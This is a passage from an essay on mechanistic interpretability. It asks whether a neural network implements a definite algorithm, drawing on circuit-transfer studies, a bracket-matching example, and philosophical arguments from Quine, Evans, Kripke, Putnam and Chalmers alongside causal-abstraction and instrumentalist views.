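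| | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Two known mechanisms, six small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap, same condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Edge overlap, different conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they use largely separate parts of a network. The control does not show that the method would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, which is likely to be harder in a pre-trained model.

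The swaps are weaker evidence than their success rate suggests. In models with at least 160 million parameters, replacing the activations at the last word with those from a prompt in another band carried over that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activations may already hold the answer. If they do, a swap would succeed whatever algorithm had produced the answer, just as the complete sum fitted every layer in the addition task.

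Whole circuits also transferred less evenly than the added edges. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* would probably count such a gap as transfer in only one direction. The two papers therefore disagree partly about what counts as a different mechanism.

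A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same models found transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% between frequency bands with words of matched length. Both studies used only one family of models, and changing word frequency is mild compared with moving the answer or adding a third person. The analysis also treats each edge as one unit across all positions in the prompt, so it could miss mechanisms that use the same edges at different positions.

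The size of the parts also matters, because two mechanisms can look like one when the parts are coarse, and one can look like many when they are fine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits for individual examples across six tasks and five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. With single neurons, the figure was 3.9%. The circuits of whole components were so general that deleting a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than deleting another task's circuit.

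### Does a partition explain anything?

We can make any hypothesis fit if we have enough freedom in how we divide up the inputs. Suppose a network rejects 700 of 1,000 badly nested bracket strings. The hypothesis that it follows NESTED on those 700 and EQUAL-COUNT on the other 300 fits perfectly, but the list of which strings belong to which rule only restates the network's answers, so we can't use it to predict the answer for a new string.

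By contrast, a boundary that someone can state in advance can turn out to be wrong. In the networks that used the first bracket to judge unfamiliar strings, sorting new strings by their first bracket would predict every answer. The boundary in Gemma partly meets this standard. It is easy to state and it held for new prompts, but the researchers found it by looking at the results, and the new prompts had the same ten-statement format. Prompts with twenty statements would be a harder test, because the hypothesis might hold for the first three statements and the last, for the first six and the last two, or for some other set.

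Finding what inside the network makes it change algorithm would be better evidence. The features that predicted the boundary in Gemma may only correlate with the change. To test whether they control it, an experimenter could copy them from a prompt in one set into a prompt in the other, then use further swaps to check whether the model now follows the first set's algorithm.

However, there may be no switch between algorithms if several mechanisms run on every input and the network adds up their effects. Suppose mechanism A favours one answer and mechanism B favours another. On one prompt, A contributes 3 and B contributes 1, so the network gives A's answer. On a second prompt, A contributes 1 and B contributes 2, so it gives B's answer. Judged by its outputs, the network seems to change algorithm, but both mechanisms are active on both prompts. Removing A on the second prompt would show whether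 the network adds the effects or uses a switch. B's lead would grow from 1 to 2 if the network adds them, and would stay the same if a switch had already turned A off.

Several studies describe such combinations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an analysis of how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, in which one mechanism estimates the sum at around 92 while others determine its last digits. For questions like the one about the cup, *Mixing Mechanisms* proposes two mechanisms besides position. One finds the statement that contains the word in the question, and the other uses a pointer to the answer.

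Researchers can test whether each mechanism in a proposed combination is needed, which helps answer the objection that a combination can fit anything. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) predicted how language models choose between "he", "she" and "they" from a mixture of three mechanisms: one that binds pronouns to people, one that favours recent pronouns and one that follows stereotypes. Leaving out the stereotype mechanism lowered the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities from 0.915 to 0.859, where 1 is a perfect match. In one model, OLMo-13B, leaving out the binding mechanism improved the prediction, which is evidence against including it for that model.

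## Is there a fact of the matter about which algorithm a network implements?

Unless a network uses randomness, its weights and the arithmetic of the computer that runs it determine its output on every input it can process. It therefore computes a definite function, even on inputs that nobody will ever try. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a complete record of the calculation for one input is a formal proof that the network gives that output. The record is a kind of explanation, but usually too long and unilluminating to be a good one.

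It is still an open question which shorter procedure, if any, the network implements. If the network departs from a procedure on some inputs, a second question is whether the departures are errors in carrying out that procedure or signs of a different one. Philosophers have debated both questions for decades, mostly in the case of people who speak a language or add numbers.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

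In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour correctly. It guides behaviour if it helps cause the behaviour, which for Quine required that the person know the rule and be able to state it.

Quine imagined two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys in one Danish school learn English from the first system, boys in another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides it.

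By this strict standard, no rule guides a bracket network, since the network cannot state one. Quine was more interested in a weaker claim, which he attributed to the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, that native speakers implicitly follow one system, so when two grammars allow the same sentences, one can be right and the other wrong. For example, one grammar might divide the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC.

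Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could show it. Speakers' judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot show it, because both grammars predict the same judgements. Asking speakers for the real parts of ABC does not help either, because nobody has yet explained what the question means. He suggested that the difference might show up in the transformations or inferences that speakers accept.

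He also noted that the question has content only if the rival systems are about equally manageable. If every alternative were too complicated to manage, a grammarian could choose the simplest system. The two procedures for NESTED, keeping a running total and deleting adjacent pairs, meet this condition because both are short.

### Causal structure as evidence

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a kind of evidence that could separate such rivals in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out his example, a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, as in "John is bald", so there are 100 sentences. Two theories give the same meaning to all of them:

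- T1 has 100 axioms, one for each sentence.
- T2 has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how a name and a predicate combine.

Evans argued that the theories differ on why a speaker understands the sentences. If T1 is right, the speaker has a separate internal state for each of the 100 sentences. If T2 is right, the speaker has 20 states, one per word, and two of them help cause the response to each sentence.

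Learning and forgetting can then provide evidence. If T2 is right, a speaker who has learned all the words from some of the sentences should understand the others without further teaching. Damage to the state for one name should affect all ten sentences that contain it, and damage to the states for one name and one predicate should affect 19. If T1 is right, damage to one state should affect only one sentence.

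With a network, an experimenter can cause the damage by ablation. An interchange intervention would be a further test. If the network has a separate state for "John", copying that state from "John is bald" into "Harry is happy" should make the network respond as if it had read "John is happy". T1 gives no reason to expect this, because it has no such state.

Wright objected that the evidence shows which abilities share a cause, but is compatible with T1 if we add that a single state helps to cause the response to every sentence containing "John". He also pointed out that Evans had only 20 states for 21 axioms. No state corresponded to the axiom about combining names and predicates, although T2 is useless without it.

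Wright preferred to think of a theory of meaning as a program that speakers embody, and he saw no reason why each axiom should correspond to exactly one physical state. Similarly, a step in a network's algorithm, such as "combine the name with the predicate", may depend on how components are connected. Someone who looks for one component per line of the algorithm could therefore wrongly conclude that the network doesn't implement it.

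### Plus, quus and mistakes

Evans's rivals agree about every sentence. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), considered rivals that agree only on the cases that have come up so far. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition of Kripke's invented function "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. All their answers fit both plus and quus, a function that gives 5 for 68 and 57. In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes a sceptic who asks this person why the answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5. The person wants to apply the same function as before, but their past answers do not show which function that was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke presented this as an argument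 against a certain conception of meaning and understanding.

Part of the problem is easy to solve for a network, because an experimenter can run the network on 68 + 57. If it outputs 125, it does not compute quus. Finite tests can never rule out every other strange function, but each remaining function either matches the network on the untested inputs or does not, whether or not anyone checks.

Suppose instead that the network outputs 5. It might be adding and making a mistake, or computing quus correctly. Examining the network's internals can help somewhat. In one network, the middle layers might compute 125 and a later component replace it with 5, so disabling that component would restore 125. In another, an early component might detect an input of 57 or more and send 5 straight to the output, so that no layer holds 125.

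The second network is a poor candidate for implementing addition. But the first can still be described in two ways. Either it adds and a faulty component then spoils the result, or it computes quus by adding and then checking the size of the numbers. Both descriptions can fit every activation and the result of every intervention, and differ only over whether the last step is part of the algorithm or interferes with it. If nothing outside the network settles that, there is no fact left for further experiments to discover.

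### Where a standard of error could come from

The trainers' purpose is one possible standard. If they wanted sums, 5 is the wrong answer. But a network that gives wrong answers may be correctly following a different rule, such as EQUAL-COUNT when its trainers wanted NESTED.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that an algorithm describes almost perfectly. Someone can always write a second algorithm that includes the exceptions, and strictly speaking the network implements that one. But if every failure becomes part of the algorithm, the network can never make an error in carrying it out. This matters for claims about representation because many philosophers hold that a state can represent something, such as two faces having the same expression, only if it could also misrepresent it. To call a state a misrepresentation, someone has to prefer a less accurate algorithm to the one that fits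 exactly.

Geiger and colleagues mention two possible reasons for that preference. One is that a larger system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it, so the network moves towards the simpler algorithm over time. For example, further training that includes 68 + 57 = 125 will push the network towards addition, but training that never includes numbers above 56 provides no such correction. This standard can therefore fail to give an answer for off-distribution inputs, which are the ones in dispute.

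The other reason is that simpler algorithms may predict more. How far this favours addition depends on how regular the network's departures from it are. Whole numbers from 0 to 99 form 10,000 ordered pairs. If the network outputs 5 only for 68 + 57, addition correctly predicts 9,999 of its answers, and it is natural to call the exception a mistake. If the network matches quus everywhere, addition predicts only the 57² = 3,249 answers where both numbers are below 57, while quus, which is also short to state, predicts all 10,000. Between these extremes, no obvious point separates a network that adds with mistakes from one that computes something else.

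### One device, two logic gates

A different uncertainty arises when people agree on how a device behaves but not on what its physical states stand for. The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a device with two inputs and one output, each with a low, medium or high voltage. The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. To describe the device as a logic gate, someone has to divide the three levels into 0 and 1.

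| Inputs | Output | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, high | Medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The device is an AND gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. More measurements would not favour either description, because both are already correct for every input. Similarly, a hidden unit in the trained XOR network could be a NAND or a NOR gate, depending on where one divides its activations.

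This ambiguity matters less for a network's outputs, because people usually decide in advance which output means "true". Inside the network, later components may provide a reason to prefer one grouping. If they respond the same way to low and medium voltages but differently to high ones, the AND description better reflects how the network uses the device. If they respond differently to all three levels, both descriptions omit a distinction that the network uses.

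As with the NAND and NOR labels, the two descriptions conflict only if someone claims that the device is really one gate and not the other.

### Can a rock run a program?

Almost anything could count as a computer if we had enough freedom to group its states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in 1988 against simple accounts of implementation, which require only that a system's physical states correspond to a program's states in the right order.

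Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, as it warms in the sun. A simple program goes through the states A, B, A, B. If A stands for "r₁ or r₃" and B for "r₂ or r₄", the rock passes through the program's states in the right order. A different grouping would make the rock run a different program.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the rock's states match only one run of the program, while a program also determines what would happen from states that did not occur. He required a match for those cases too. On his account, the program's state has several components, the physical system must have a part corresponding to each one, and the causal relations among the parts must match the program's transitions. If the state has two components that can each take ten values, the match must cover all 100 combinations.

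Interchange interventions test requirements of this kind in networks. But the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that even algorithms that satisfy these requirements become easy to find if analysts may recode a network's activations however they like. Requiring each variable to occupy its own group of units would be too strict a remedy for trained networks. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers found the two-step algorithm for comparing pairs in one such network only after rotating its activations. So a satisfactory standard has to allow some recodings and exclude others.

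### A network that fits neither rule

In the bracket example, a network might label every training string correctly but reject only 700 of the 1,000 badly nested strings withheld from training. EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED would both match the network on the training strings, but neither would match all its labels on the withheld ones. Realists, defenders of causal abstraction, relativists and instrumentalists would each describe this network differently.

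### Realism about mechanisms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They call this the ur-explanation, the idealised account of how the network behaves on an input distribution in terms of the structures the network has learned. They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations, which is much more demanding than matching outputs.

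Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for realism by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle for scientific theories to make accurate new predictions if they were far from the truth. They apply the argument twice. First, a network that predicts new data well probably contains representations that correspond to real features of the world. Second, an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer, and identifies representations that pass causal tests, probably corresponds to the network's ur-explanation. They conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

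The argument gives better support for the claim that an explanation is approximately true than for the claim that it is the only correct one. If two incompatible explanations predict the activations equally well, the argument supports both equally. Faithfulness alone cannot single one out either, because the complete record of the calculation matches every activation perfectly, and any shorter explanation requires someone to decide which details to leave out.

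Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this choice depends on what the explanation is for. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision," and add that the measure of precision is also a choice. A realist can reply that maps of different scales can all accurately show the same landscape. The dispute is over whether one of the shorter descriptions is the right one, since everyone agrees that the weights and activations are definite.

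For the bracket network, a realist would expect a definite mechanism that may be neither EQUAL-COUNT nor NESTED. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. A researcher could look for activations that record whether closing brackets have ever outnumbered opening ones. If the network computes this and later layers use it unreliably, the network could arguably be called a flawed version of NESTED. If it never computes anything like this, NESTED is the wrong account of how it handles even the training strings, although NESTED's outputs on those strings are perfect.

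### Causal abstraction as the standard

Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if some recoding from an allowed class makes groups of the network's variables correspond to the algorithm's variables, and corresponding interventions have the same effects in both. This definition does not appeal to an ideal explanation.

A strength of this definition is that someone who knows the correspondence between the algorithm and the network can use it to control the network. They can change one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others as they were, and predict the result. Geiger and colleagues argue that it is hard to see what more anyone could demand from an explanation of one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time.

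However, the answer depends on which class of recodings is allowed, and Geiger and colleagues do not name one correct class. They are inclined to keep a permissive definition of implementation and accept that many true claims of implementation explain very little. A good explanation should also help predict what the system will do on new inputs, after further training, or on new versions of a loosely defined task.

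For example, suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the two-step algorithm explains this ability, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the variable for "the second pair matches" at best represented only whether two faces match. A recoding that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to support predictions like this.

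This answers the charge of triviality, but if implementation is easy to achieve, the fact that a network implements NESTED may not be what a researcher wanted to know. The researcher wants to know which of the implemented algorithms will keep working, and Geiger and colleagues hold that this also depends on how the system learns.

Strictly, the bracket network implements neither rule once the withheld strings count as inputs, because neither rule reproduces the network's outputs on them. On the training strings alone, interventions could still separate the rules. With a suitably restricted class of recodings, a researcher might find the counts that both rules need but not the nesting check that only NESTED needs. The idea that correction identifies errors does not help choose between the rules, because further training on the original strings would not favour either one.

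### Answers relative to a question

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that no explanation of a network is correct independently of a purpose. Anyone who asks for an explanation has to make three choices, often without noticing:

- μ, the questions that the explanation should answer and how much each one counts. A question might be what the network would output if someone set a certain activation to zero.
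- E, the set of admissible explanations, such as circuits or short algorithms.
- D, the measure of error.

The score of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest score, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when the questions are interchange interventions that all count equally and every wrong answer has an error of 1.

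The paper works through a tiny network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input x. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it equals x. The admissible explanations are the four possible circuits, with any unit outside the circuit set to 0. The table gives each circuit's average error when x is 0 and 1 equally often. The last column covers five equally common questions: what the network outputs normally, and what it outputs when someone sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1.

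| Circuit | Normal output only | Normal output and interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

If only normal outputs count, three circuits tie. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. These two units play identical roles, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. The interventions break the tie because setting B to 1 when x is 0 makes the network output 1, while the circuit with only A still outputs 0.

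This approach can show when researchers who seem to disagree are answering different questions. Once the three choices are fixed, which explanation scores best is an objective matter. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

The paper also asks researchers to check whether an explanation says anything about what the network learned. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper's remedy is to apply the same method to B networks with random weights. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

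(1 + k) / (B + 1).

In one test, simple classifiers used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Their success was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment.

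Researchers can choose the questions, the admissible explanations or the error measure to favour the answer they want. The paper concedes that its framework does not prevent this, and says only that they should report their choices. A realist can also object that some sets of questions are better than others. In the two-unit network, for example, interventions reveal something that the outputs alone do not.

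The framework can accommodate much of this objection. If at least one admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can remove explanations from the tie but never add any. A tie is therefore a case of ignorance if some further question would break it, and could be a case of indeterminacy only if it survived every possible question. The paper describes identifiability as a precondition for realist claims and does not reject realism.

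Suppose each question is which label the bracket network gives to a string, and the admissible explanations are EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED. Both rules make no errors on training strings. If a share s of the questions concern the withheld strings, the average error is 0.3s for NESTED and 0.7s for EQUAL-COUNT. NESTED is the unique best explanation for any s above zero, but it is wrong on 30% of the withheld strings. The paper calls this misspecification, meaning that even the best admissible explanation fits poorly.

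The ranking also depends on the error measure. NESTED errs only by rejecting strings that the network accepts, while EQUAL-COUNT errs only by accepting strings that the network rejects. Someone who wants to be warned about badly nested strings that the network will accept might count NESTED's errors three times as heavily. NESTED's score would then rise to 0.9s, and EQUAL-COUNT would become the better explanation for that purpose.

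### Instrumentalism

An instrumentalist treats an explanation as a tool for prediction or control and sets aside the question of whether it describes what the network really does. Li and colleagues took this view of the attention patterns in their bracket networks. The view is appealing because researchers can measure how well an explanation predicts without first agreeing on what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

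When several tools, such as EQUAL-COUNT and NESTED, have equally perfect records, it is hard to decide which to trust on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that offers predictions without reasons to an oracle, which people can trust only because of its record or other outside evidence. The same applies to an explanation chosen only for its past success. Huang and colleagues' error predictions suggest that causal evidence may give a better reason for trust.

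An instrumentalist can accept that evidence and use it to choose tools without concluding that the chosen tool is a true description. But usefulness also needs careful measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a usefulness benchmark can produce false discoveries if it has no comparison with random networks and no estimate of uncertainty.

On the bracket network, the most useful forecast may not involve an algorithm at all. Score each prediction about a withheld string by its squared error, with 1 for rejection and 0 for acceptance. EQUAL-COUNT, which always predicts acceptance, has an average error of 0.70. NESTED, which always predicts rejection, has an error of 0.30. A forecast that gives every string a 70% chance of rejection does better than both:

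0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

The network is deterministic, so the 70% reflects the forecaster's ignorance. The forecast would be enough to estimate how many of the next 1,000 similar strings the network will reject. It would not identify which ones, or predict the effect of ablating an attention head.
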